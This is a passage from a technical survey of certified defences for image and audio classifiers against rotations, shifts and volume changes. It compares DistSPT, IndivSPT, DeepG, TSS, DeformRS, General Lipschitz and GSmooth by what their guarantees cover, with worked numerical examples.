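On MNIST, the certified accuracy at 50° is 0.82. On ImageNet, bounding the error takes 74 seconds per image on a server with 128 threads and 766 seconds on the computer that produced the other results.

As with DistSPT^D, the ImageNet bounds come from sampled attack angles, so these certificates formally hold only against random attacks. The two ImageNet rows also differ in pixel noise (0.50 for 50 copies and 0.40 for 200), so the extra copies may not explain all of the rise from 0.11 to 0.16.

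The CIFAR-10 result at 30° is low partly because the outer smoothing is wide (σ = 40°). About seven of the 50 random angles are beyond 60°, the largest rotation used to train the network, but under the radius formula at most three of the rotated copies can fail.

### Comparison with the population-wide bound

The MNIST rotation results for the two variants aren't comparable, because the attacks ranged up to 90° for DistSPT^D but only up to 50° for DistSPT^x. Three other settings use the same attack range and number of outer copies for both variants.

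On CIFAR-10 with 50 copies, separate bounds raise the certified accuracy at 30° from 0.19 to 0.22. This gain is small, considering that the smaller E also let Fischer and colleagues use less pixel noise and a more accurate network. The network for DistSPT^x correctly classified 70% of otherwise unaltered images with the vignette and blur, compared with 56% for the other network.

The ImageNet comparison is cleaner because both variants used the same network. With 50 copies, DistSPT^x reached a certified accuracy of 0.11 at 30°. DistSPT^D reached 0.12 with q_E = 0.75, but only 0.06 with q_E = 0.99. Separate bounds for each image therefore give about the same accuracy as the smallest population-wide bound (q_E = 0.75), without leaving up to a quarter of the images uncovered.

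The difference is largest for MNIST digits that the attacker can shift by up to two pixels along each axis. With 200 copies, the certified accuracy at radius √2 is 0.85 with separate bounds and 0.49 with the population-wide bound. The average E is 0.56 instead of 0.65, so with pixel noise of 0.25, about 1.3% of the noisy copies can disagree instead of 0.5%, before any allowance for sampling. But DistSPT^x also used wider outer smoothing here (2.5 pixels instead of 1.5), so the error bound may not explain the whole difference.

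### What certified accuracy promises

A certified accuracy of 0.90 on the MNIST test set means that we can expect the classifier to be right at least about 90% of the time on new digits from the same population, even if each is rotated by the worst possible angle up to 30°. This figure is an estimate, and with 1,000 test images its 95% confidence interval would be about 88% to 92%. Up to 1% of the certificates may also be false.

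As with q_E, the attacker can choose the angle but not the image, and the population must stay the same.

The guarantee is about average accuracy. If 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures arrive after rotations of up to 30°, we can expect the classifier to be right on at least about 220 of them, whatever the angles. It will probably be right on many others too. But the system can't identify which 220 the guarantee covers, so certified accuracy is useful for comparing classifiers but not for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

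### Why the received image cannot supply the bound

If the receiver tries to certify the received image by treating it as an original and calculating E from it, E can be too small because resampling has already blurred the image.

Suppose the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) from earlier continues with black pixels on both sides. Its largest interpolation error for any two shifts is 0.61, which occurs when both are half-pixel shifts. An attacker shifts the row by half a pixel and sends (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The same calculation on this new row gives a largest error of only 0.25.

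An inner classifier stable to changes of length 0.3 would meet the receiver's bound. But the proof requires stability to changes of length 0.61, so the certificate would be invalid. DistSPT^x can calculate a valid bound only from the original image.

### Linear bounds through the network

DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), certifies an ordinary network on known test images without smoothing or a vote. For each pixel of the rotated image, it finds one linear function of the angle that stays below the pixel's value and another that stays above it. It then calculates similar bounds for each layer of the network. If these bounds show that the correct class has the highest score over the whole range of angles, DeepG certifies the image.

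Linear bounds are tighter than intervals because they capture how pixels change together. If the row of five pixels shifts right by t, where t is between 0 and 1, the third pixel is 1 − t and the fourth is t. Interval analysis puts each between 0 and 1, so it can only bound their sum between 0 and 2. The linear functions add up to exactly 1 for every t. If a network's score were this sum minus 0.5, linear bounds would prove it positive for every shift, but intervals would not.

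Under rotation, a pixel's value usually follows a curve, so there is a gap between the straight lines that bound it from below and above. This gap can grow from layer to layer, especially for a wide range of angles or a deep network.

Unlike the smoothing certificates, DeepG's certificates are deterministic, so they can't fail because of an unlucky sample. Fischer and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 87% for MNIST rotations of up to 30°, at 35 seconds per image, and 97% with more computation. On CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 62.5% for rotations of up to 10°. Fischer and colleagues add that DeepG doesn't scale to the large networks used for ImageNet.

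The vignette that makes the smoothing method feasible doesn't help DeepG much. In tests on 100 images per dataset, adding it raised DeepG's certified images from 86 to 87 on MNIST but lowered them from 65 to 32 on CIFAR-10. On a CIFAR-10 network retrained with vignetted images, DeepG certified only 23 with the vignette.

### Covering the range with sampled angles

TSS (transformation-specific smoothing), the method of Li and colleagues, doesn't use a vote over angles for rotations. Its smoothed classifier votes only over pixel noise, like that of Cohen and colleagues. To certify a known original x for a range of angles S, TSS does the following:

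1. It chooses N evenly spaced angles α_1, …, α_N in S and rotates x by each of them.
2. It calculates an upper bound M on the pixel distance from any rotated version of x to the nearest of these samples.
3. It certifies each sample against pixel noise and takes the smallest radius, R.

If every sample has the same class as x and M is less than R, then every rotation of x by an angle in S has that class. In symbols, the condition is

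max over α in S of min over i of ‖T_α(x) − T_{α_i}(x)‖ < R,

where R = (s/2) min over i of (Φ⁻¹(p_A^(i)) − Φ⁻¹(p_B^(i))).

Here s is the standard deviation of the pixel noise, and p_A^(i) and p_B^(i) bound the vote shares for sample i.

Suppose the attacker can shift the row of five pixels right by up to one pixel. If we sample only shifts of 0 and 1, the row shifted by half a pixel is 0.71 away from both samples. If we sample every quarter of a pixel, no shifted row is more than 0.18 from the nearest sample. Certifying the five sampled rows, each with a pixel radius above 0.18, is then enough to cover every shift in the range.

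This argument avoids the interpolation error of the previous methods because it compares only images that have been resampled once. Sampling more angles makes the distance to the nearest sample as small as we like, but it does not change the difference between transforming twice and transforming once.

### Bounding the distance between samples

Measuring distances at some of the infinitely many angles between two samples doesn't give an upper bound on the distance at the others. Li and colleagues therefore calculate a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the squared distance to a sample can change with the angle. Pixels far from the centre contribute more to L because they move faster as the picture turns. Bright areas and sharp edges also increase L.

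They then measure the squared distance on a finer grid of angles between the samples. If two neighbouring grid points are h degrees apart, the squared distance between them can exceed the average of its two end values by at most Lh/2. For example, if the end values are 0.04 and 0.06, L = 50 and h = 0.001, the squared distance is at most 0.075, so the distance is at most about 0.27. (Li and colleagues' formula adds Lh instead of Lh/2, which makes the bound slightly looser but still valid.)

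Using two grids saves a lot of computation, because measuring a distance is fast but certifying a sample takes up to 10,000 noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report a setting with 556 samples and a finer grid of 200 points between each pair. Calculating M took less than two seconds on average, and only the 556 samples needed a vote. For each sample, the program stops drawing noisy copies as soon as it has shown that the radius exceeds M. If one sample fails, the program stops and does not certify the image.

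### How TSS compares

On 500 ImageNet images, TSS achieved a certified accuracy of 30.4% for all rotations of up to 30°. The choice of pixel noise matters a lot:

| Pixel noise s | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy, ±30° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 1.00 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

Despite its proof, TSS was only slightly more accurate than an ordinary network under the strongest attacks that Li and colleagues tried on ImageNet, with 37.8% accuracy compared to 37.0%. They explain that rotation alone is a weak attack on ImageNet, and that TSS loses some accuracy on unaltered images.

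The next table gives Li and colleagues' comparison of certified accuracy under rotation. Their figures for Fischer and colleagues' method match those of DistSPT^x.

| Dataset and attack range | DeepG | DistSPT^x | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | at most 85.8% | 82% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 62.5% | 37% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 10.6% | 22% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet, ±30° | – | 16%, random attacks only | 30.4% |

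The DeepG figure for MNIST is from the easier range of ±30°, which is why it is only an upper limit for ±50°.

TSS is best in every row. DeepG is well ahead of DistSPT^x for small rotations on CIFAR-10 but falls behind for larger ones. The networks and training also differ, so the table compares complete systems rather than the certification methods alone.

Li and colleagues criticize Fischer and colleagues' approach on ImageNet because its bounds aren't tight enough and because it certifies only against random attacks, while TSS covers every angle in the range. Both criticisms are fair for these results, but the second doesn't apply to MNIST and CIFAR-10, where Fischer and colleagues bounded the error over the whole attack range.

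The table also covers only known originals. Li and colleagues aim to find the transformations that leave the class of a given clean image unchanged. DistSPT^D can also certify a received image, though E may not hold for the image's original. Its certified accuracy is lower partly because it can do this.

### Whether TSS needs the untouched image

In the NeurIPS 2020 version of their paper, Fischer and colleagues dismissed TSS as a practical defence, writing that Li and colleagues "require access to the unperturbed image to evaluate their classifier". The corrected 2021 version drops this claim and groups TSS with DistSPT^x and DeepG, whose results hold on average for new images but can't certify any particular one.

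The 2021 description is accurate for the version of TSS that Li and colleagues published that year. TSS predicts a class by adding pixel noise to the received image and taking a vote, which requires neither the original image nor the attacker's angle. Certifying an image does require the original, because TSS has to rotate it to each of the sampled angles.

The same is true of DistSPT^x. Its two votes predict a class without using E, so the system can classify any image it receives. It needs the original image only to calculate E and issue a certificate.

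The 2020 criticism therefore applies to certification but not to prediction. It referred to an early draft of TSS and doesn't fit the published method. A company could use TSS to classify every image it receives and rely on the 30.4% as an average for rotated ImageNet pictures, but it couldn't certify to a user that a particular picture has the same class as its original.

Running the certification on a received image x′ wouldn't solve this, because rotating x′ back doesn't restore x exactly. The certificate would also cover x if R were larger than M plus a bound on the remaining difference, but that bound, like E, would have to hold for the unknown original.

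### Noise fitted to each image

A similar problem can occur with pixel noise, even though subtracting the attacker's change exactly restores the original. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) gives each pixel its own amount of noise, because some pixels matter more to the classifier than others. Its reported certified accuracy is up to 182.6% higher than that of earlier methods at large radii.

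Their theorem multiplies the noise in pixel i by a factor σ_i. If R is the usual radius for the same vote shares, the class stays the same for every change δ such that

‖(δ_1/σ_1, δ_2/σ_2, …)‖ ≤ R.

Suppose an image has two pixels with factors 0.5 and 2, and R = 0.6. The certificate allows a change of 0.3 in the first pixel alone or 1.2 in the second alone. The ordinary radius, which has to hold in every direction, is the smallest factor times R, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

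The theorem uses the same factors for the original image x and the attacked image x + δ. This condition holds if the factors are fixed in advance for all images. But Hong and colleagues also use neural networks to choose the noise, and if such a network calculates the factors from the image, an attack can change them too. The receiver would then take a vote with the factors for x + δ, while the certificate for x applies to a vote with the factors for x. To take the certified vote, the receiver would have to know the factors for the original image.

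TSS uses the same classifier for certification and prediction, so its certified accuracy on test images also applies, on average, to new images under attack. If the noise changes with the input, the theorem alone doesn't guarantee even that average, because the system may classify the attacked image with different noise. Dual Randomized Smoothing, the method of Sun and colleagues, avoids this because its certificate also covers the choice of noise level, so the original and the attacked image get the same one.

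## The individual guarantee: bounding the error from the received image alone

A received image limits what its original could have looked like. For example, if a large area is completely black after a small rotation, the matching part of the original must have been black too. IndivSPT, the individual method of Fischer and colleagues, uses such limits to find every original that could have produced the received image. It then bounds the interpolation error for all of them at once.

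### What IndivSPT promises

Suppose a receiver gets an image x′ and assumes that an attacker produced it by rotating some original by an angle in the attack range Γ. An IndivSPT certificate guarantees, with 99% confidence, that every original that could have become x′ in this way, including the true one, has the same class as x′.

The 99% covers only the random angles and pixel noise drawn during certification. IndivSPT has no q_E because its error bound doesn't depend on a population of images. The attacker can therefore choose the image as well as the angle, and a change of camera doesn't invalidate the certificate. IndivSPT assumes only that each pixel of the original lies between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so the possible originals include many that no camera would produce.

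### Why the bound must hold for the original

For each smoothing angle β, E must be at least as large as the distance between T_β(x′), which the receiver can calculate, and T_{β+γ}(x), which depends on the unknown original x and the unknown attack angle γ. Estimating the error from x′ instead of x could make E too small, because x′ is blurred and may have a smaller interpolation error.

IndivSPT replaces the unknown original with the set of all possible ones:

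T_Γ⁻¹(x′) = {x : T_γ(x) = x′ for some γ in Γ}.

If we transform this whole set by β + Γ, the result contains T_{β+γ}(x), whatever the true x and γ are. This gives a bound that the receiver can calculate:

‖T_β(x′) − T_{β+γ}(x)‖ ≤ max ‖T_β(x′) − T_{β+Γ}(T_Γ⁻¹(x′))‖.

Fischer and colleagues put the largest error of x over all attack angles on the left side, which makes the inequality too strong. Suppose the attacker can shift a row of pixels right by 0 to 1 pixel, and the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) arrives. Only a shift of exactly 0 or exactly 1 could have produced this row, because any other shift would have spread the white pixel over two. Neither shift averages pixels, so the right side is zero for a smoothing shift of half a pixel. But if the original was the same row, a half-pixel attack on it would cause an error of 0.61.

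This slip doesn't affect the certificate, because the proof for a received image uses only the error at the attacker's actual angle, and the right-hand side does bound that error.

### Working back to the original pixels

Finding the exact set of possible originals would be very hard, so Fischer and colleagues calculate a range for each original pixel instead. The ranges together contain every possible original, along with some impossible ones. The algorithm works as follows:

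1. For each received pixel, it finds where in the original the software could have sampled it. A single angle would give a point. A range of angles gives a short arc, and the algorithm encloses the arc in a box.
2. It looks at each grid cell that the box overlaps, where a cell is a square with four original pixels at its corners. From the value of the received pixel, it calculates a range for each corner pixel.
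3. If the box overlaps several cells around the same original pixel, it joins their ranges into one that contains them all, because the sampled point could be in any of these cells.
4. It intersects the ranges that different received pixels give for the same original pixel, because the original has to agree with all of them.
5. It repeats the calculation with the narrower ranges.

The second step uses the formula for bilinear interpolation. Suppose that the original pixel p has weight w in the average that produced the received value p′. The other three pixels share the remaining weight 1 − w, and at first each of them could be anything from black to white. If all three are white, p has its smallest possible value, and if all three are black, it has its largest. So p lies between

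1 − (1 − p′)/w and p′/w.

The weight varies within the box, and a smaller weight gives a wider range. The algorithm therefore uses the corner of the box (within the cell) furthest from p, where the weight is smallest. The range at this corner contains the ranges for all other points.

### An example with one pixel

Fischer and colleagues give an example in which the attacker rotated a digit by an angle between 23° and 26°. The image is centred at (0, 0) and pixels have odd coordinates, so neighbouring pixels are 2 units apart. They use the received pixel at (5, 1) to infer what they can about the original pixel at (3, 3).

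Rotating the point (5, 1) back by 23° to 26° gives a box from 4.06 to 4.21 horizontally and from 2.85 to 3.11 vertically. The actual arc only runs from about 2.87 to 3.09 vertically. The box is taller because interval analysis lets the sine and cosine of the angle vary independently.

The box crosses the line at height 3, so it overlaps two cells that have (3, 3) as a corner. In the upper cell, the furthest point from (3, 3) is (4.21, 3.11), where the weight of the pixel at (3, 3) is

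(5 − 4.21)/2 × (5 − 3.11)/2 ≈ 0.373.

The paper doesn't give the received value, but 0.90 fits its results. The other three pixels contribute at most 0.627 to this value, when all are white. The pixel at (3, 3) must therefore contribute at least 0.273, and since its weight is 0.373, its value must be at least 0.73.

In the lower cell, the furthest point is (4.21, 2.85) and the weight is about 0.365, which also gives a lower limit of about 0.73 (the paper prints 0.72). The upper limits from this calculation are 2.41 and 2.46, while the paper prints 2.48 for both. The difference doesn't matter because no pixel can be brighter than 1.

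The two printed ranges, combined and capped at 1, give a range from 0.72 to 1. The other received pixels narrow this to between 0.73 and 1. The receiver can therefore tell that this pixel was bright without knowing the exact angle or any other pixel of the original.

### Refining the ranges and discarding angles

After the first pass, the algorithm has a range for each pixel and can use these ranges instead of allowing any value from 0 to 1. To see how much this can help, suppose the five-pixel row arrives as (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) and the attacker shifted the original right by 0.4 to 0.6 pixels.

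Each received pixel is a weighted average of the original pixel in the same place and the one to its left. If the average is 0 and both weights are positive, both originals must be black. Three received pixels are black, so all of the original pixels except the third must have been black. The first pass gives no useful limit for the third pixel, because either of the received 0.5s could have come mostly from a neighbour.

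In the second pass, the neighbours are already known to be black, so the third pixel alone must account for both 0.5s. Its weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, so its value must be at least 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. Two passes have narrowed the original down to (0, 0, p, 0, 0), with p between 0.83 and 1.

Fischer and colleagues tested refinement on 20 MNIST images, each rotated by three random angles. The first few repetitions reduced E a lot and later ones helped little, but each took almost no extra time. They use ten repetitions in their experiments. In later repetitions, the furthest corner doesn't always give the widest range, so the algorithm has to calculate the range at all four corners and join the four ranges.

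The algorithm also splits the attack range into small pieces and works back to the original separately for each one. For some pieces, the ranges for a pixel don't overlap. For example, if the attacker had shifted the row by 0.1 to 0.3 pixels, the fourth received pixel would require the third original pixel to be at least 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67, which is brighter than white. No original could have produced the received row with such a shift, so the algorithm discards this piece.

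Discarding pieces saves time, reduces E and narrows down the angles the attacker could have used. If only angles between 6° and 7° remain, the attacker must have used one of them, so a certified radius of 7° would be enough even if the attack range was 10°.

The algorithm must allow for rounding, or it may discard the true angle. If an image file stores the value 0.5 as 128/255, the receiver sees about 0.502. If the algorithm treated the two received values of 0.502 as exact, the third pixel would have to be slightly brighter than white at every shift, so no possible original would remain. Allowing each received value to be off by half a brightness step solves this. Fischer and colleagues report that all their estimates of E include rounding errors.

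### From possible originals to E

To bound the error for a given smoothing shift, the algorithm applies the smoothing and attack shifts together to the ranges for the original image. It then compares the result with the received image after the smoothing shift alone.

In the row of five pixels, a smoothing shift of 0.5 turns the received row into (0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Shifting the possible originals (0, 0, p, 0, 0) by the total of 0.9 to 1.1 pixels puts the third pixel between 0 and 0.1, the fourth between 0.75 and 1, and the fifth between 0 and 0.1. The largest differences between the shifted received row and the shifted originals are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for these pixels, so the bound is √(0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.61.

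This equals the true error. With the same attack range and no splitting, interval analysis gave 0.73 when the original was known. IndivSPT does better here because it works from the exact attacked image, whereas DistSPT has to cover every image the attack could produce. For larger images, the uncertainty about the original usually outweighs this advantage.

The ranges for the original don't depend on the smoothing angle, so the algorithm calculates them once per image. It then uses random smoothing angles to find an upper limit on ρ_E, as DistSPT^x does. This limit applies to every possible original at the same time, so the votes and the radius formula work as before.

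### Results on MNIST

Fischer and colleagues tested IndivSPT on three attacked versions of each MNIST digit, each made with the worst of 100 random rotations or shifts. They used pixel noise of 0.3, 200 outer copies and an E of 0.45, though for shifts 0.45 was only the starting value.

| | Rotation, ±10° | Shift, ±1 pixel along each axis |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct on attacked images | 82% | 75% |
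| Certified to match the original | 81% | 59% |
| Seconds to bound the error | 0.26 | 14.14 |
| Seconds for the votes | 25.03 | 19.89 |

These figures come from the 2021 correction. The NeurIPS version by Fischer and colleagues gave 98% correct under rotation, with 76% of these certified.

For rotations, the smoothed classifier certified nearly as many images as it classified correctly, which suggests that its accuracy limits the result more than the radius does. The attack range is narrow compared with the outer smoothing of σ = 30°, so the radius still exceeds 10° even if about a quarter of the 200 rotated copies fail.

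The individual guarantee covered fewer digits and a narrower range of rotations than the distributional one. DistSPT^D correctly classified and certified 91 of 100 attacked digits for rotations of up to 30°, while IndivSPT certified 81% for up to 10°, and some of its certificates may be for a wrong class.

The 59% for shifts may overstate the share of images certified against every allowed shift. Fischer and colleagues counted an image as certified if its radius was at least 1 pixel, but covering the largest diagonal shifts takes a radius of 1.41 pixels. A radius of 1 leaves out the corners of the square of allowed shifts, which make up about 21% of its area.

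Bounding the error took about 54 times as long for shifts as for rotations. Fischer and colleagues explain that the algorithm could discard fewer possible originals for shifts. Shifts also have a second parameter, which multiplies the number of pieces. Splitting each parameter's range into 20 parts gives 20 pieces for a rotation, 400 for a shift and 8,000 for a transformation with three parameters. For this reason, a NeurIPS reviewer of their paper doubted that the inverse could be calculated efficiently for transformations with many parameters, such as those that move each part of a picture separately.

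### Why it fails on large photographs

On ImageNet, the same algorithm produces an E of around 40, while Fischer and colleagues consider values up to about 2 manageable. Absorbing an error of 40 with 2,500 noisy copies per angle would require pixel noise with a standard deviation of about 15.

They report a pattern of artefacts in the calculated originals, where the algorithm can't narrow down the pixel values enough. The formula for the range suggests one reason. A received value p′ narrows the range of an original pixel with weight w only if p′ is less than w or more than 1 − w. Midway between four pixels, each weight is 0.25, so a received value between 0.25 and 0.75 doesn't narrow the range of any of them in the first pass.

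MNIST images are mostly black, so the first pass determines many original pixels exactly, and refinement can work inwards from them. Photographs contain many medium tones, so refinement has far fewer known pixels to start from.

Larger images also need the attack range to be split into more pieces. A 1° rotation moves a pixel at the edge of a 28-pixel-wide digit by about a quarter of a pixel, but one at the edge of a 224-pixel-wide photograph by about two pixels. If the box for a received pixel extends beyond the four cells around an original pixel, that original pixel can have zero weight, and its range then stays at 0 to 1. Keeping the boxes equally small for the photograph therefore takes about eight times as many pieces.

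Errors also add up over more pixels in a larger image. Inside a circular vignette, an E of 0.45 on MNIST allows a typical error of about 4.6 brightness steps (out of 255) per pixel. In a colour photograph 224 pixels wide, an E of 2 allows only about 1.5 steps per colour value, and an E of 40 allows about 30.

The calculated originals can therefore look fine and still be useless for certification. Fischer and colleagues write that a person or a neural network could easily recognise the refined ImageNet pictures, which they see as promising for future work. But a picture can still be recognisable with an error of 30 steps, while the inner vote needs a guarantee about its exact pixel values.

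### Lost information and loose bounds

E can be large for two reasons. The attack may have destroyed information, so that very different originals lead to exactly the same received image. Or the algorithm may be too crude to rule out originals that could not have produced that image. Better algorithms can help only with the second problem.

A half-pixel shift can destroy fine detail. It averages each pair of adjacent pixels, so a long row that alternates between black and white turns grey, and a row that was already grey stays grey. The two received rows differ only at the ends, so to recover the original row, the receiver would have to work inwards from the edge, one pixel at a time. Rounding can add an error of one brightness step per pixel, so after 100 pixels the uncertainty can reach 100 of the 255 steps.

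Rotation also moves the corners of an image out of the frame. IndivSPT is computed without the original image, so its error bound can't rely on those corners having been black, even on MNIST. The bound has to allow every value from 0 to 1 for the missing parts, so Fischer and colleagues found the vignette crucial there too.

The bounds are loose because interval analysis ignores how pixels depend on each other. For example, if a received value of 0.5 is the average of two original pixels, one must be dark if the other is bright, but the ranges allow both to be white.

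Fischer and colleagues don't measure how much of the ImageNet error comes from each cause. They describe the calculated set as too large an over-approximation, which suggests that loose bounds cause much of the error.

Tighter bounds exist for the easier problem where the original image is known. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) builds on DeepG and reports significant certification results on TinyImageNet, a version of ImageNet with small images. DeepG's linear functions could in principle record such dependencies between original pixels. But this work starts from a known image, so it doesn't show how to work back from a received one.

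### Clipped sound

The clearest case of lost information comes from an experiment with sound. Fischer and colleagues changed the volume of 100 recordings of spoken commands by up to 1.05 decibels, then bounded the error using only the changed recordings. They used 100 random smoothing volumes for each recording.

For 92 recordings, E was at most 0.0055, and the errors were mainly from rounding. For 68 of these, E was at most 0.005, the value that DistSPT used for sound. E was far larger for the other eight recordings because the increase in volume had clipped many parts of the signal to 1 or −1.

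An increase of 1.05 decibels multiplies the signal by about 1.13. If a received value is 1, the original could have been anything from 0.89 to 1, but turning the volume back down always gives 0.89. One clipped value can therefore cause an error of up to 0.11, and 100 can cause an error of up to 1.1, more than 200 times the E of 0.005.

No algorithm can reduce this uncertainty without making assumptions about the original, because the different originals produce identical files. A large E is the right result here, and the system should refuse to certify the recording. DistSPT^D would use its fixed E of 0.005 for the same recording and might issue an invalid certificate.

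The experiment measured only the error bounds, so we don't know how many of the 92 recordings IndivSPT could have certified.

### Images from outside the attack range

The certificate covers only originals within the assumed attack range. Suppose the range is ±10° and an attacker turns a handwritten 6 upside down. The received image looks like a 9, and IndivSPT may certify that every original within 10° of it is a 9. This certificate is valid, but it doesn't cover the true original.

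The method can't detect this attack because the set of possible originals is never empty, however the image was made. A range of ±10° includes 0°, so the attacker might have done nothing, and the received image itself is always a possible original.

An attack from outside the range can even make certification easier. Suppose the receiver allows for shifts of up to 0.3 pixels in either direction, but the attacker shifts (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) right by half a pixel. The received row is (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). No allowed shift except zero could have produced this row, so the only possible original is the received row itself. A shift of zero has no interpolation error, so E can be almost zero. An inner classifier that is stable to changes of length 0.1 would be enough for a certificate, although the true original would require stability to changes of length 0.61.

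If the attack range doesn't include zero, some received images are impossible. Suppose the attacker must have shifted the row right by 0.4 to 0.6 pixels, and the received row is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The white pixel is an average of two original pixels, so both must have been white. But then at least one neighbour of the received white pixel would be grey. Both are black, so the algorithm discards every piece of the range.

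If there are no possible originals, the guarantee that they all have the same class is trivially true. A program that treats the largest error over an empty set as zero might then issue a worthless certificate. The receiver should instead reject the image, since an empty set proves that the assumptions about the attack are wrong.

The guarantee depends on how the image was rotated and saved, as well as on the angle. The inverse calculation is specific to bilinear interpolation, and Fischer and colleagues write that other kinds would require a different algorithm. If the attacker uses bicubic interpolation, or saves the rotated picture as a JPEG, which slightly changes its pixels, the true original may not be in the calculated set even if the angle is within the range.

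## What later smoothing methods bound, and what they promise

IndivSPT works back from the received image to every possible original, whereas four later methods start from a known original. The four differ in how they handle transformations that don't compose. DeformRS lets the attacker change only the parameters, before any resampling. General Lipschitz excludes transformations that resample. GSmooth trains a neural network to imitate the transformation, and CC-Cert considers a random transformation rather than the worst one.

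To compare the guarantees of later smoothing methods, we need to know which image each certificate starts from, which error it bounds, whether that bound is proved or estimated, and what any probability ranges over.

### DeformRS: adding the angles before resampling

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) smooths over the points at which the original image is sampled. In its most general version, each point moves by its own random amount, and the certificate limits the Euclidean length of all the displacements together. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy is 60% for displacements of length 2, measured in pixels. This allows only very small changes, since shifting a whole CIFAR-10 image by one pixel moves 1,024 points by one pixel each, a displacement of length 32.

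For rotations and shifts, Alfarra and colleagues therefore add the random numbers to the angle or the shift. If the attacker chooses γ and the smoothing draws β, the base classifier labels

T_{γ+β}(x).

The computer adds the two angles and then resamples the original image once. The two transformations compose by construction, so the interpolation error never occurs.

For rotations, β is drawn evenly from the range −λ to λ instead of a bell curve, and the certified radius is λ(p_A − p_B). An attack that rotates the image by γ shifts this range by γ, which replaces a share γ/(2λ) of the angles. In the worst case, all the lost votes were for class A and all the new ones are for the runner-up. With λ = 90° and vote shares of 90% and 10%, a rotation of 20° replaces a ninth of the angles, so class A keeps at least about 79% of the votes. The two classes tie at 72°, which is the certified radius.

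For rotations of up to 10°, Alfarra and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 39% on ImageNet and 91.8% on CIFAR-10. TSS reached 70.6% on CIFAR-10.

However, someone who receives only the attacked image can't compute the certified vote. In the row of five pixels, the attack and the smoothing each shift the pixels by half a pixel. DeformRS combines them into one whole-pixel shift, which keeps the row sharp, and labels the result. The receiver has to apply the smoothing shift to a row that the attack has already blurred. The certificate covers only the sharp row, and a network may label the blurred one differently.

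For scaling, the two votes would differ even without a pixel grid. If the attacker enlarges a picture by a factor of 1.2 and the receiver enlarges the result by 1.1, the total factor is 1.32, but DeformRS adds the changes of 0.2 and 0.1 and gets 1.3.

The DeformRS certificate therefore doesn't cover a received image, and its certified accuracy doesn't carry over to received images even as an average. This is weaker than what DistSPT^x and TSS provide, since their certified classifiers work on whatever image arrives. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that Fischer and colleagues, Li and colleagues and DeepG assume a different kind of attack, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The DeformRS assumption fits an attacker who sets the angle in software that still holds the original image, such as a simulator that renders a scene. If someone has already rotated and saved the image, the DeformRS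 radius is only a heuristic guarantee, like BaseSPT's.

### General Lipschitz: certificates from a calculated slope

Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *General Lipschitz*, consider only resolvable transformations, where applying two in a row is always equivalent to applying a single one. They aim to certify combinations, such as a brightness change together with a shift, without deriving a new formula for each.

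Let h be the smoothed classifier's average probability for the correct class. As the attacker moves the parameter β away from zero, h may fall, and the class is safe as long as h stays above one half. Korzh and colleagues limit how steeply h can change. Their limit is the product of two factors, one that depends only on h and one that depends only on β. Adding up the second factor along the path from no attack to β gives a number ĝ(β), which measures how much harm the attack can do. Adding up the inverse of the first factor gives a function ξ, which measures how much harm the class can take before it loses its majority. The certificate holds if

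ĝ(β) < ξ(1/2) − ξ(1 − h).

For a composable transformation with Gaussian smoothing, ξ(h) = σΦ⁻¹(h) and ĝ(β) is the length of β, so the condition becomes ‖β‖ < σΦ⁻¹(h). This is the familiar radius for the case where the runner-up has all the remaining votes. For example, with σ = 50 pixels, a shift of 56 pixels along each axis has length 79, so h must be at least 94.3%.

Many combinations have no such formula, so a program estimates the two functions. At each point on a grid of attack parameters, it draws random transformed copies and calculates how fast the probability of each copy changes with β. It then constructs the worst possible classifier by giving it the copies whose probability grows fastest, until their share equals h. The average over these copies gives the slope at that point. The program interpolates between grid points.

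The theorem requires upper bounds on the slope, but using a finite sample or interpolating between grid points can give a value that is too low. Korzh and colleagues show that the curves hardly change with more samples or a finer grid, and they discuss how to estimate the remaining error. A large error is therefore unlikely, but the printed algorithm adds no margin for these errors, and the stated 99.9% confidence covers only the sampled value of h. The result is a certificate in the usual sense where the formula is exact, but elsewhere it depends on a numerical estimate.

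Korzh and colleagues' method certified 49% of 500 ImageNet pictures for shifts of up to 56 pixels along each axis, compared with 28% for TSS. When brightness could also change by up to 20%, it certified 46% and TSS 2%. These figures depend on shifts being resolvable, which requires whole-pixel shifts and a treatment of the border that preserves composition. Korzh and colleagues leave transformations with interpolation errors to future work and don't certify rotations.

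The certificate starts from a known test image. If the received image's brightness has already been changed, one could in principle certify that image and reach the original by reversing the change, as long as no pixel has reached pure black or white. Korzh and colleagues don't make this argument, and it wouldn't work for blur, which has no inverse.

### GSmooth: a network that imitates the transformation

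Some transformations have no simple formula at all. Zoom blur, for instance, imitates a photograph taken while the lens was zooming. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second neural network, the surrogate, to produce the same result as the real transformation. They give it the form

H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₁ encodes the parameter θ, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns the sum of the two codes back into an image.

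This form makes it possible to measure how badly the surrogate fails to compose. Suppose that the attacker applies it with parameter ξ and the smoothing then applies it with θ. If the code of the attacked image has grown by exactly what F₁ adds for ξ, the two parameters simply add up. Usually it hasn't. Let D be the largest difference between the two rates of growth, over all allowed attacks. Hao and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₂ to the codes to absorb this difference, much as the inner vote of Fischer and colleagues absorbs the interpolation error. With noise σ₁ on the parameter itself, the radius is

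r = (1/(2M))(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where M = √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²).

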